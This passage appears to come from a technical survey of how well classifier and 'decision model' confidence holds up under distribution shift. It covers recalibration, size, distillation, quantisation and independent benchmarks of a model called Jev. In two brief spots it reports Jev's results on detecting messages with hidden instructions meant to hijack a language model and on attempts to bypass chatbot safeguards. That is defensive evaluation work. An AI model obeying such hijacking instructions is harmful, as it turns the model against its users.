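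More varied training data improved calibration on new subtypes. Calibration held on new dog breeds, with 117 dog subtypes in training, while overconfidence was greatest in categories with few subtypes. Even with the number of images per category fixed, Su and colleagues found that raising the number of subtypes from one to four shrank the rise in ECE from 31 points to 23. Pretraining also helped. On the ImageNet test, ECE rose by 12.8 points for a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine categories, compared with 19.2 points for a network trained from scratch.

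Fitting a temperature on familiar subtypes lowered ResNet-50's ECE on new subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet (18%) and from 19.3 to 8.3 points on iNaturalist (57%). The reduction was smaller on ImageNet because the network was nearly calibrated on the familiar subtypes, so the best temperature was only 1.2 and confidence hardly changed. On iNaturalist the network was 10 points overconfident on familiar species, so the best temperature was 1.65, which happened to improve calibration on new species too.

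### Lowering confidence in advance

If accuracy usually falls further than confidence, a developer can try to lower confidence beforehand. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and compared ways of doing this on eight tasks with realistic changes in the inputs, such as mammograms from other scanners and wildlife images from cameras in new places.

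Two of the methods work during training. Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one:

ỹ = (1 − λ)y + λ/K

Here y is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others, and K is the number of categories. With the study's λ of 0.05 and four categories, the training target is 0.9625 for the right category and 0.0125 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation keeps the labels unchanged and adds a penalty for concentrated probabilities to the training loss. Using both methods together gave the lowest ECE on changed inputs in seven of the eight tasks when the probabilities weren't adjusted afterwards, and neither method was as consistent alone. In two of the tasks, the combination gave half the ECE of ordinary training.

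Post-hoc methods, such as temperature scaling, adjust a classifier's probabilities after training. Roschewitz and colleagues found that these methods worked best on changed inputs when the calibration data included a few images unrelated to the task. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every category. The same photographs helped classifiers of both chest X-rays and animals.

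Adding irrelevant pictures to the calibration set can reduce overconfidence on changed images. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives every image a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90 of 100 calibration images. No correction is needed, so the best temperature is 1. Then add 10 texture photographs, which also get a confidence of 0.9 but have labels that give each category a probability of one half. The confidence that best fits all 110 images is (90 + 5) / 110, or 0.864, and the best temperature rises to about 1.2. On changed images where the classifier is right 80% of the time and its confidence would have been 0.9, its overconfidence falls from 10 points to 6.4. On familiar images, it becomes 3.6 points underconfident.

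With temperature scaling, the textures lower the classifier's confidence on every input rather than helping it recognise unfamiliar ones. More complex methods can choose a separate temperature for each input, but Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods once all of them used the textures. They also found that, as the example implies, methods that did better on changed inputs tended to do worse on familiar ones, in five of the eight tasks. A company whose inputs are nearly all familiar would therefore be worse off using such a method, unless errors on the rare unfamiliar inputs are much more expensive.

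Averaging the probabilities of several models also improved calibration on changed inputs. With such ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lowered it too far.

### Newer models that start out underconfident

Not all classifiers are overconfident on changed inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, the vision transformer and Swin). The newer networks were more accurate on ImageNet but had a larger expected calibration error (ECE), and they were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 9.4 points, almost all from underconfidence. The vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8 points.

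The newer networks did better on damaged photographs. Their ECE fell as the damage increased, while the older networks' ECE rose. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer networks' ECE also fell, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set of natural photographs that an older network had misclassified, the newer networks' ECE stayed about the same, while the older networks became extremely overconfident.

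Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar photographs with a mean confidence of 77%, so the gap g, confidence minus accuracy, is −9 points. Changing the photographs lowers its accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by 12. The new gap is −9 + 20 − 12 = −1, so the network is almost perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

Recalibration on familiar photographs removes this safety margin. It would raise the network's mean confidence to 86%, and if the change again lowered confidence by 12 points, the network would be 8 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues observed the same effect in real networks. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4 points to 1.6 but raised it on ImageNet-A. It also raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and by 3.4 at the highest. The recalibrated newer networks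 still had a lower ECE under severe changes than the recalibrated older ones.

The fitted temperature is therefore useful for judging whether recalibration might worsen calibration on unfamiliar inputs. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which usually helps on harder inputs too, as it did for Su and colleagues. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which improves calibration on familiar inputs but may worsen it on unfamiliar ones.

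The advantage of the newer networks did not fully carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and the vision transformer to four collections of medical images, the smallest with 780 ultrasound pictures. On all four, the two networks that use convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) were better calibrated than the two transformers, whether the networks were newer or older. In Minderer and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, networks without convolutions had been among the best calibrated. On damaged pictures of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer networks' stability on ImageNet to earlier training on vast numbers of similar photographs, which a hospital doesn't have for its own scans.

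### Experiments with text

Su and colleagues did not test language, and text has no obvious equivalent of blurring an image. The nearest equivalent is to train a text classifier on one source and test it on another. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) did this for three tasks with five kinds of encoder, including BERT. In one task, they trained the encoders to recognise praise and criticism in film reviews and tested them on restaurant reviews. All five encoders were worse calibrated on the new source in all three tasks. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, had found that label smoothing helped with new sources of text, so this remedy worked for text before it worked for images.

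Recalibrating on familiar text also helped on unfamiliar text, much as it did with images. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), encoders had an ECE of about 0.13 on texts from their training source and 0.195 to 0.226 on texts from other sources. A temperature fitted on the familiar texts lowered the ECE on the unfamiliar ones to between 0.10 and 0.12. Fitting the temperature with labels from the new source could have lowered it to about 0.06. The temperature fitted on familiar texts therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the calibration error that any single temperature could remove.

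*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* gives a similar figure for Laya, an encoder that works as a decision model. A correction fitted on clean text kept 63% of its benefit when the test texts contained the most harmful of several kinds of alteration. Across 33 versions of the model, the correction improved calibration in 31 when the fitting and test questions came from the same collections, but in only 21 when the test questions came from a collection left out of the fitting. A language model generated the questions and labels, so results on customers' messages could differ. The study also cites an experiment by Teke (2026) on a Turkish decision model, in which temperature scaling improved calibration on the development data but raised the error on new support questions from 0.027 to 0.045.

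As with images, the direction in which such a correction errs depends on whether the model starts out overconfident. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, includes a set of questions on which one commercial model was underconfident every time, and every fitted temperature was below 1. Recalibration harmed EVA in this same situation. *TypedBench* also includes a more drastic change, in which the correct option is missing from the list. Without a "none of the above" option, the commercial model was nearly as confident as when the right answer was available, despite its underconfidence on ordinary questions.

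### When people disagree about the label

These experiments all treat one label as the truth, even when people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 moderators judge a forum post abusive and 40 judge it acceptable. A dataset that keeps only the majority view will label the post "abusive". A classifier that predicts majorities well can give "abusive" a probability of 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated against such labels, even though a randomly chosen moderator would agree with a probability of only 0.6. Which probability is right depends on whether a company wants to know the majority view or how contested the post is.

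Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the full distribution of people's votes. The comparison used two datasets that keep every vote. CIFAR-10H has about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 small images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each sentence pair, on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah scored both temperatures against the votes, using a Brier score that covers all the categories. The temperature fitted to single labels did worse for all nine combinations of model and data. The average difference in Brier score was only 0.003 for images, because people mostly agree on what the images show, but 0.079 for sentence pairs. For sentence pairs, the temperature fitted to the votes was also more than twice as high as the one fitted to single labels.

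Part of the difference for text probably comes from the examples rather than the type of label, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different sentence pairs. The votes came from ChaosNLI, which gathers ambiguous pairs, while the single labels came from a separate set. For the smallest model, DistilBERT, on one half of ChaosNLI, the temperature fitted to the votes cut the ECE from 0.241 to 0.041 even against majority labels. The model was far too confident on these harder pairs, and hidden disagreement can't explain that, since it doesn't affect how well confidence matches the majority.

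The effect of disagreement is easier to see on the other half, where the temperature from the votes improved DistilBERT's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised its ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. No single temperature was best for both measures. A benchmark with one label per question would have given a better score to the model that expressed less of the disagreement.

### Does small size matter?

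Small classifiers might be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs simply because they are small. Testing this requires models that differ in size and little else. Xiao and colleagues came close to this by comparing the standard version of each of their five encoders (109 to 140 million parameters) with its large version (335 to 350 million). Developers had trained both versions in the same way on the same amount of text. The large versions were usually slightly worse calibrated on familiar text but better calibrated on text from new sources. They were also more accurate on both. Minderer and colleagues found the same reversal in calibration in most of their families of image networks.

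Larger models may be better calibrated on changed inputs mainly because they are more accurate. If a model's accuracy falls less when the inputs change, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is smaller, even if its confidence behaves no differently. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example with chat models that state their confidence in words. Median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and calibration improved in larger models because their accuracy rose towards that level. These numbers are not class probabilities, so the comparison with classifiers is loose. The best temperature also varied widely with the type of question. For one model with seven billion parameters, it was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions that play on common misconceptions.

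Other comparisons show no benefit from size. Su and colleagues found that ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, had an ECE of 21.2 points on new ImageNet subtypes, while ResNet-50, with about 25 million, had 21.7. The smaller network did better on three of the four larger image sets and worse on one. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with size among networks they trained from scratch. They also found that a vision transformer with earlier training on a large general collection of images was much better calibrated on changed inputs than one of the same size trained from scratch.

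More training data alone does not reliably improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues increased the number of pretraining images 300-fold, and one network's ECE on ordinary photographs stayed at about 0.018. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a text model was 4.8 points overconfident after training on 5% of the available examples and 6.6 points overconfident after training on all of them. The type of data may matter more. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, those pretrained on satellite data were worse calibrated on damaged images than those with general pretraining, in all 15 combinations of damage type and severity.

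Clean comparisons between decision models are rare. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) released six encoders with 17 million to one billion parameters, and they were overconfident on tasks absent from their training data. But Stekel trained the smaller ones partly to imitate the larger ones, so differences between them could come from the training method as well as size. The three smallest did well on private tests of mostly familiar skills but scored close to the bottom of the scale in new domains. Even perfect calibration would not make these three useful there, because they would have to defer nearly every decision.

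For a buyer, accuracy on changed inputs is probably a better reason than calibration to prefer a larger model. Minderer and colleagues compared a large network with a smaller one that was slightly better calibrated but had an error rate 8 percentage points higher. In a simulation where each network could defer its least confident cases at a fixed penalty, the large one had the lower total penalty unless they deferred more than about 70% of cases.

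### Distillation and quantisation

Developers often make a small model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student can learn the teacher's overconfidence along with its knowledge. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher, a language model, answered 44.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a mean confidence of 74.5%. A student trained on its probabilities got 26.6% right with a confidence of 48%, so it was overconfident by 21 points.

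The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal signals. It got 50.3% of the questions right with a confidence of 52%. A student that learned from this classifier instead was right 29.4% of the time with a confidence of 35.5%, about 6 points too high. Better training targets removed most of the overconfidence without making the student larger. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that in image networks, students of well-calibrated teachers were also well calibrated. When the teacher was overconfident, training on blends of two images partly corrected the student's calibration. These findings matter for decision models because many of their developers use larger models' answers as training labels.

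Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the network smaller and faster. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Proskurina and colleagues reduced language models to 4 bits per parameter. Calibration error rose, most of all on inputs where the original model was already uncertain. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that quantisation also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which makes any confidence threshold less effective at separating them.

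Quantisation reduces accuracy more on changed inputs. It adds small rounding errors to a network's raw scores, and these change the answer only if the top two scores are close together. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that in a vision transformer, the top score's lead over the second fell from 3.78 to 2.05 on damaged photographs, while the rounding errors stayed about the same size. The share of photographs that the full network got right and the quantised one got wrong therefore rose, by 2.7 percentage points at 8 bits and 19.5 at 3 bits. A developer who checks a 3-bit model only on familiar inputs will miss most of this loss.

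*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested the effect of quantisation on models that match images with text. Quantisation tended to improve calibration in models trained on carefully selected data and to worsen it in models trained on noisy data from the web. The part of each model that processes text was more sensitive to quantisation than the part that processes images. Since the effect can go either way, a quantised model's calibration needs to be measured directly rather than inferred from the full model's.

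### Why the results differ

In both Su and colleagues' and Hekler and colleagues' experiments, changed inputs usually raised confidence relative to accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar images determined whether this made calibration better or worse. That gap seems to depend more on how developers trained a network than on its basic design. Su and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt from scratch on broad categories, and it was overconfident on familiar images. Hekler and colleagues used a larger ConvNeXt that had already been trained on a much bigger collection, and it was underconfident. They did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the earlier training, the methods that discourage high confidence or something else.

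The way testers compute ECE can also affect the result. Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones depending on the number of confidence groups. Differences of one or two points between studies therefore mean little, but a rise of 20 points on new subtypes is too large to explain this way. Su and colleagues got almost the same result when they formed the groups differently, and the Brier score and log loss also got worse.

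Researchers who change inputs artificially know what caused the result, whereas real changes usually mix several causes. In one of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks, the two sets of chest X-rays differed in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence, so the result can't show how much each difference contributed. But an experiment that blurs every photograph equally leaves out much of what happens in practice, where only some inputs change, the base rate may shift at the same time, and the change may be one no researcher thought to test.

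A company also cannot learn from an experiment how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The average gap depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, as it did when the bank's Portuguese messages became more common.

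## Independent tests of decision models on new tasks

Since September 2026, outside researchers have tested finished decision models, chiefly Jev, on tasks they chose themselves. The tasks were new in that the testers had not adapted Jev to them. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data, so Jev may have seen the same texts in training.

### Multiple-choice questions

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the largest test, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026). They turned 37 public datasets into 346,009 requests to Jev 1.13.0, for less than ten dollars in total. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged.

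Across 279,925 answers on the 22 multiple-choice datasets, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and weighting every dataset equally gives an average ECE of 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its ECE was generally highest where its accuracy was lowest.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 98.8% | 0.005 |
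| CLINC150 | Sort requests into 150 intents or "out of scope" | 89.5% | 0.025 |
| Belebele | Answer questions about a passage in 122 language varieties | 86.7% | 0.015 |
| Banking77 | Sort bank messages into 77 categories | 79.7% | 0.087 |
| AfriXNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, in 18 languages | 64.0% | 0.165 |
| Emotion | Name the emotion in a short post | 58.5% | 0.279 |

The low ECE on ARC is weak evidence of calibration, because a model that is right 98.8% of the time and always states a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE of only 0.012. Belebele is better evidence. Accuracy ranged from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, yet the ECE was 0.015, and 98.7% of the more confident half of the answers were right. Jev must have lowered its confidence on many of the harder questions. However, the ECE was pooled across languages, so overconfidence in some could have cancelled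 out underconfidence in others. Calibration was much worse on AfriXNLI, where 16 of the 18 languages are African.

On Banking77, the ECE of 0.087 is almost identical to the 0.086 that Islam measured on a smaller sample of the same messages. The result is worst on Emotion, but that dataset takes its labels from the hashtags in the posts. A model that classifies a post correctly is marked wrong if the hashtag names a different emotion, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from label noise.

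Deußer and colleagues also had Jev rate texts on graded scales. Its scores correlated strongly with human ratings of how similar two sentences are (0.89), but much less with ratings of summaries (0.55) or of how helpful a chatbot's answer is (0.40). The researchers did not measure calibration for these questions.

The researchers also sent the same requests to two open language models and read each option's probability directly from the model's output. The ECE, averaged over the 33 datasets with a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.184 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Jev was better calibrated than Qwen on the large multilingual datasets, but averaged across all 33, TypeSafe's special training gave it no visible advantage over Qwen, an ordinary language model.

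### Yes-or-no questions

Jev's yes-or-no probabilities were less reliable than its multiple-choice ones, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the number of questions in a request. On eight datasets with one question per request, the average probability of "yes" was 46.5%, but "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052.

Even a small bias of this kind can matter at a threshold of 0.5. In a set of 116 messages, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model, Jev flagged only half the attacks and raised no false alarms. It still ranked the messages well, giving a randomly chosen attack a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless message 98% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the attacks.

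Jev's probabilities were too high when a request included many labels, most of them rare. They averaged 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied, and the ECE was 0.168. GoEmotions, one of the datasets used for this test, has 28 emotion labels, of which usually only one or two apply to a comment. Jev scores each emotion separately, so its probabilities cannot reflect this.

Deußer and colleagues chose new thresholds for four datasets, using 1,000 labelled examples from each, then applied those thresholds to the test data. The table gives F1 scores. For datasets with several labels, micro-F1 pools the decisions across all labels, and macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual labels.

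| Task | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Find eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service (micro-F1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Find 28 emotions in comments (macro-F1) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Detect toxic messages to a chatbot | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Find legally void clauses in German consumer contracts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tuning the threshold helped where Jev ranked cases well but the original threshold was in the wrong place. It did not help with the German contracts, because Jev did not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to work. A new threshold also does not correct the probabilities themselves.

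### Confidence as a filter

Jev's confidence was also useful for selective prediction. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77 and from 58.5% to 73.3% on Emotion. On ANLI, whose sentence pairs people wrote to make language models fail, it rose from 73.9% to 86.9%.

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev 1.13 with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model that reasoned before answering and stated a probability for each option. The table gives Jev's result first. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

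| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medical examinations) | 1,373 | 74.8% / 82.7% | 0.063 / 0.146 | 0.845 / 0.801 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 78.4% / 78.2% | 0.141 / 0.141 | 0.766 / 0.732 |
| DiagnosisArena (difficult published cases) | 915 | 59.8% / 82.4% | 0.105 / 0.084 | 0.645 / 0.768 |

On the examination questions, Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol and better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. But when each model answered only the half or so of the questions it was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol matched Jev there despite its worse ranking because it made fewer errors overall, 237 compared with Jev's 346.

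Jev's calibration would matter to a hospital that had no labelled examples and set the threshold at 0.9. The hospital would accept 53% of Jev's answers, of which 6.6% would be wrong, and 93% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, of which 14.1% would be wrong. If it had labelled examples, it could raise the threshold for GPT-6 Sol, and Jev's advantage would disappear.

No threshold made Jev reliable on the difficult cases. It gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9 in only 17% of them, and about one in four of those answers was wrong.

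Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev on 34 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported its accuracy (61.8%), its mean confidence (0.676) and a Brier score that covers all the options (0.577), but did not compute ECE because calibration estimates are unstable in small samples. A rough calculation supports this decision. If a perfectly calibrated model's 34 answers fell evenly into five groups, with confidences from 0.55 to 0.95, its ECE would be about 0.12 by chance alone, which is higher than Jev's ECE on two of the three larger benchmarks.

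The clinical-trial study by He and colleagues used a newer version, Jev 1.14.0, on 2,048 questions about whether a patient met a given condition. When Jev answered all the questions about a patient in one request, its ECE was 0.034 on mostly synthetic patient summaries and 0.035 and 0.096 on two sets of hospital records. Despite this low average calibration error on the summaries, 10% of the answers there with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong (20 of 196). On the two sets of hospital records, 3% (19 of 560) and 12% (20 of 172) of such answers were wrong.

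### Social-science labels and confidence stated in words

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev 1.13 on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 texts, and based their main results on 15 of the tasks. They compared it with 19 language models that gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with their answers. Before the main test, they registered the prediction that Jev would have a lower median ECE than any of these models. Earlier research had found that language models overstate their confidence when they put it in words, whereas TypeSafe trains Jev specifically for calibration.

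Jev's median ECE was 0.157, lower than 16 of the 19 models'. Three Claude models from Anthropic had lower medians than Jev: Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). Ibrahim and Zaki offer two possible explanations: Jev was probably trained on commercial decisions, which are very different from contested social-science categories, and a stronger model has fewer errors to be overconfident about.

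The margin is less certain than the medians suggest. The 95% intervals for Jev and Opus 5 overlap, and Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev when Ibrahim and Zaki put equal numbers of answers in each confidence group. Jev's figure of 0.157 is also not directly comparable with the figures from Deußer and colleagues, because it uses Jev's rescaled confidence, and rescaling can make an overconfident model look better calibrated.

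Some very small open models had a lower median ECE than Jev but were of little use. Verdict, with 0.15 billion parameters, had a median ECE of 0.086, but on the median task almost none of its answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and its confidence was a much poorer guide than Jev's to which answers were correct.

On the median task, 38% of Jev's answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 81.5% of those were right. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted at least 85%, which Jev reached on six of the 14 tasks where it gave any answers with that much confidence. The worst failure was on a task about how much empathy people show in online peer support, where Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the texts but was right on only 38% of those.

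None of the 19 language models had a macro-F1 above chance on that task either. In an earlier study, an encoder trained on labelled examples of the task scored 71.6, compared with 33.3 for chance and 26.9 for Jev. The labels evidently follow a rule that a model can learn from examples but cannot work out from the question alone. A company whose categories have unwritten rules could see the same combination of high confidence and low accuracy.

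Ibrahim and Zaki also expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on features of Indian English, because annotation models usually do worst on dialects. Instead, its ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models they tested on that task and less than half Jev's median on similar tasks. They caution that one dialect task cannot show that Jev treats dialects fairly in general. But the result does show how hard it is to predict where calibration will fail.

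Jev's confidence was still good enough to save money. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answers when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56% as much as using Gemini alone, with a median accuracy of 67.4% compared with Gemini's 67.8%.

### What training for decisions adds

*EO-Jev* (Abouelhadid, Abuhani and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of decision training by comparing d3-flash, an open decision model with 8.4 billion parameters, with Qwen3.5-9B, the language model its developers started from. Both models answered the same questions about aerial and satellite images in the same format, in 30 tests from 23 public benchmarks. Comparisons between Jev and other models cannot show what decision training contributes, because the models differ in many other ways.

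Decision training improved calibration, lowering the ECE in 24 of the 30 tests. It also improved accuracy in 23, but mostly by small amounts, so most of the ability to read the images came from the original model.

Abouelhadid and colleagues then trained d3-flash further on labelled aerial and satellite images to produce EO-Jev, which is unrelated to TypeSafe's Jev. Accuracy rose by an average of 23.8 percentage points in the 18 tests from image collections used in this training, and by 8.0 points in the 12 from other collections. But calibration error increased in some of the 30 tests, and the researchers name calibration under distribution shift as a remaining problem. A developer who specialises a decision model should therefore measure its calibration again, even if its accuracy has improved.

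### When none of the answers fits

MetaMedQA includes 162 questions whose correct answer is "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose that option for only 17 of them, and GPT-6 Sol did no better. A hundred of the questions concern an organ that does not exist. Jev picked an ordinary medical answer for 52 of these and "None of the above" for 38.

Jev used similar options more often in other tests. In CLINC150, it labelled 78% of the out-of-scope requests "out of scope", and 94% of the requests it gave that label were out of scope. In the clinical-trial test, it identified 68% of the insufficient-information cases among the patient summaries and 56% of those in one set of hospital records. Qwen Flash, the language model that He and colleagues used for comparison, identified only 10% in that set of records.

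The instructions may explain part of the difference. The study by He and colleagues defined "insufficient" as meaning that required information was missing or unresolved, and told both models when to use it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no warning that some questions had no answer, and did not test whether one would help Jev. In earlier work on MetaMedQA that they cite, such a warning raised the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-4o recognised from 4% to about half.

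Training can also help. On benchmark questions about objects that were not in the picture, d3-flash correctly declined to answer 30% of the time and EO-Jev 74%. None of EO-Jev's training images came from that benchmark, but its training data did include questions about absent objects.

### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant details

A model can do well on a famous problem and fail on a new version of it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 answers from Jev 1.13.0 on psychological tests that people often get wrong. One test checks whether people realise that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

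Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev the original question 500 times, and it was right every time. They then asked about a different occupation and activist group, and Jev was wrong all 500 times, with a mean confidence of about 95%. The repetition showed that the answers were stable, but it tested only two questions, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and asked each 500 times. Jev was always right on eleven of them and always wrong on nine, and 54% of all its answers were wrong.

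Jev's performance carried over to some new versions. It was right every time on three reworded trick questions, including a puzzle about one's place in a race. Its failures on the conjunction problem are more worrying for users because its confidence in the wrong answers was high enough to pass almost any threshold.

Other effects appeared mainly where confidence was already low. In one task, Jev had to recommend a sentence of three to nine months for shoplifting, and the request mentioned an irrelevant roll of two dice. The recommended sentence averaged 6.3 months when the dice showed 2 and 6.8 months when they showed 12. In another task, Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% of the time when the order was reversed. Mean confidence never exceeded 18% in the sentencing task or 34% in the programme task, so a sensible confidence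 threshold would have sent these cases to a person.

AA-Symmetry tests many models for such order effects, but their size also depends on the question. When Deußer and colleagues moved every option to a different letter on 2,207 examination questions, Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested five open decision models that imitate Jev's format. One task was to say whether a second sentence follows from a first. The test used ordinary pairs from the e-SNLI dataset and misleading pairs from HANS, where the sentences share many words but the second often doesn't follow. For example, "the lawyer beside the banker sneezed" contains the words "the banker sneezed", but the lawyer sneezed, not the banker.

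| Model (billions of parameters) | Ordinary pairs: accuracy, ECE | Misleading pairs: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1 (0.8) | 86.3%, 0.037 | 66.3%, 0.213 |
| Tev1 (4) | 93.3%, 0.029 | 93.3%, 0.030 |
| Nimble (9) | 93.7%, 0.024 | 89.3%, 0.087 |
| Clef Flash (9) | 88.3%, 0.069 | 92.3%, 0.075 |
| Clef (27) | 92.7%, 0.049 | 94.0%, 0.032 |

The smallest model was well calibrated on ordinary pairs, but on misleading pairs its mean confidence was 0.876 and its accuracy was 66%. The misleading pairs mostly did not fool the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model did as well as any of them, so size alone does not explain the differences.

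Damage to the text had smaller effects. Typing errors in a fifth of the longer words lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 10 points and changed 17% of its answers. Its ECE rose by 0.03, which could be due to chance. The same errors changed 5 to 8% of the answers from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing capitals and punctuation changed no model's ECE by more than 0.05. Similarly, with photographs, new subtypes caused more overconfidence than visible damage did.

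Delaunay also generated 300 emergency-department notes from templates. The four larger models each got at least 97% of the notes right but had ECEs of 0.09 to 0.11. Models this accurate can hardly be overconfident, so nearly all of that calibration error was underconfidence. Unfamiliar text can therefore also make a model's confidence too low.

Asking several questions at once could change the answers. When Delaunay put a multiple-choice question before a yes-or-no question in the same request, the smallest model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 92.0% to 82.7% on ordinary pairs. An unrelated question, such as whether the text was in English, had little effect. According to TypeSafe's documentation, questions do not affect each other this way in Jev. In the study by He and colleagues, 54 of Jev's 2,048 answers differed between asking the questions one at a time and asking them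 together. They ran each mode only once, so the differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Familiar tasks and leaked answers

All the datasets in the study by Deußer and colleagues were public before Jev came out, and one result suggests that Jev may have been trained on some of the answers. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev cannot write out intermediate steps. But on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, it scored higher in subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than in the others (91.3%). Both open language models did worse in the calculation subjects, and so did Jev on C-Eval, a similar Chinese collection.

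Deußer and colleagues looked for simple kinds of memorisation. Moving the options to different letters did not change accuracy, so Jev had not just learned that the answer to a given question was C. When they hid the question and showed only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev had not just learned which option was right in each set. Jev could still have memorised whole questions with their answers, which they consider the most plausible explanation. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, but they left it to future work.

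Leaked answers can improve calibration scores as well as accuracy, but they probably don't fully explain Jev's good results. Its ECE was lower on C-Eval (0.014), where its results showed no such sign of leakage, than on MMLU (0.025).

If calibration depended mainly on how familiar the inputs were, it would get steadily worse from old public benchmarks to restricted records and newly generated material. The table lists some of Jev's results in that order. For the games, accuracy means agreement with a reference player's move.

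| Task | Chance that Jev had seen the inputs | Accuracy | ECE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | High: old public benchmark | 96.5% | 0.019 | Deußer and colleagues |
| Emotion | High: widely used public benchmark | 58.5% | 0.279 | Deußer and colleagues |
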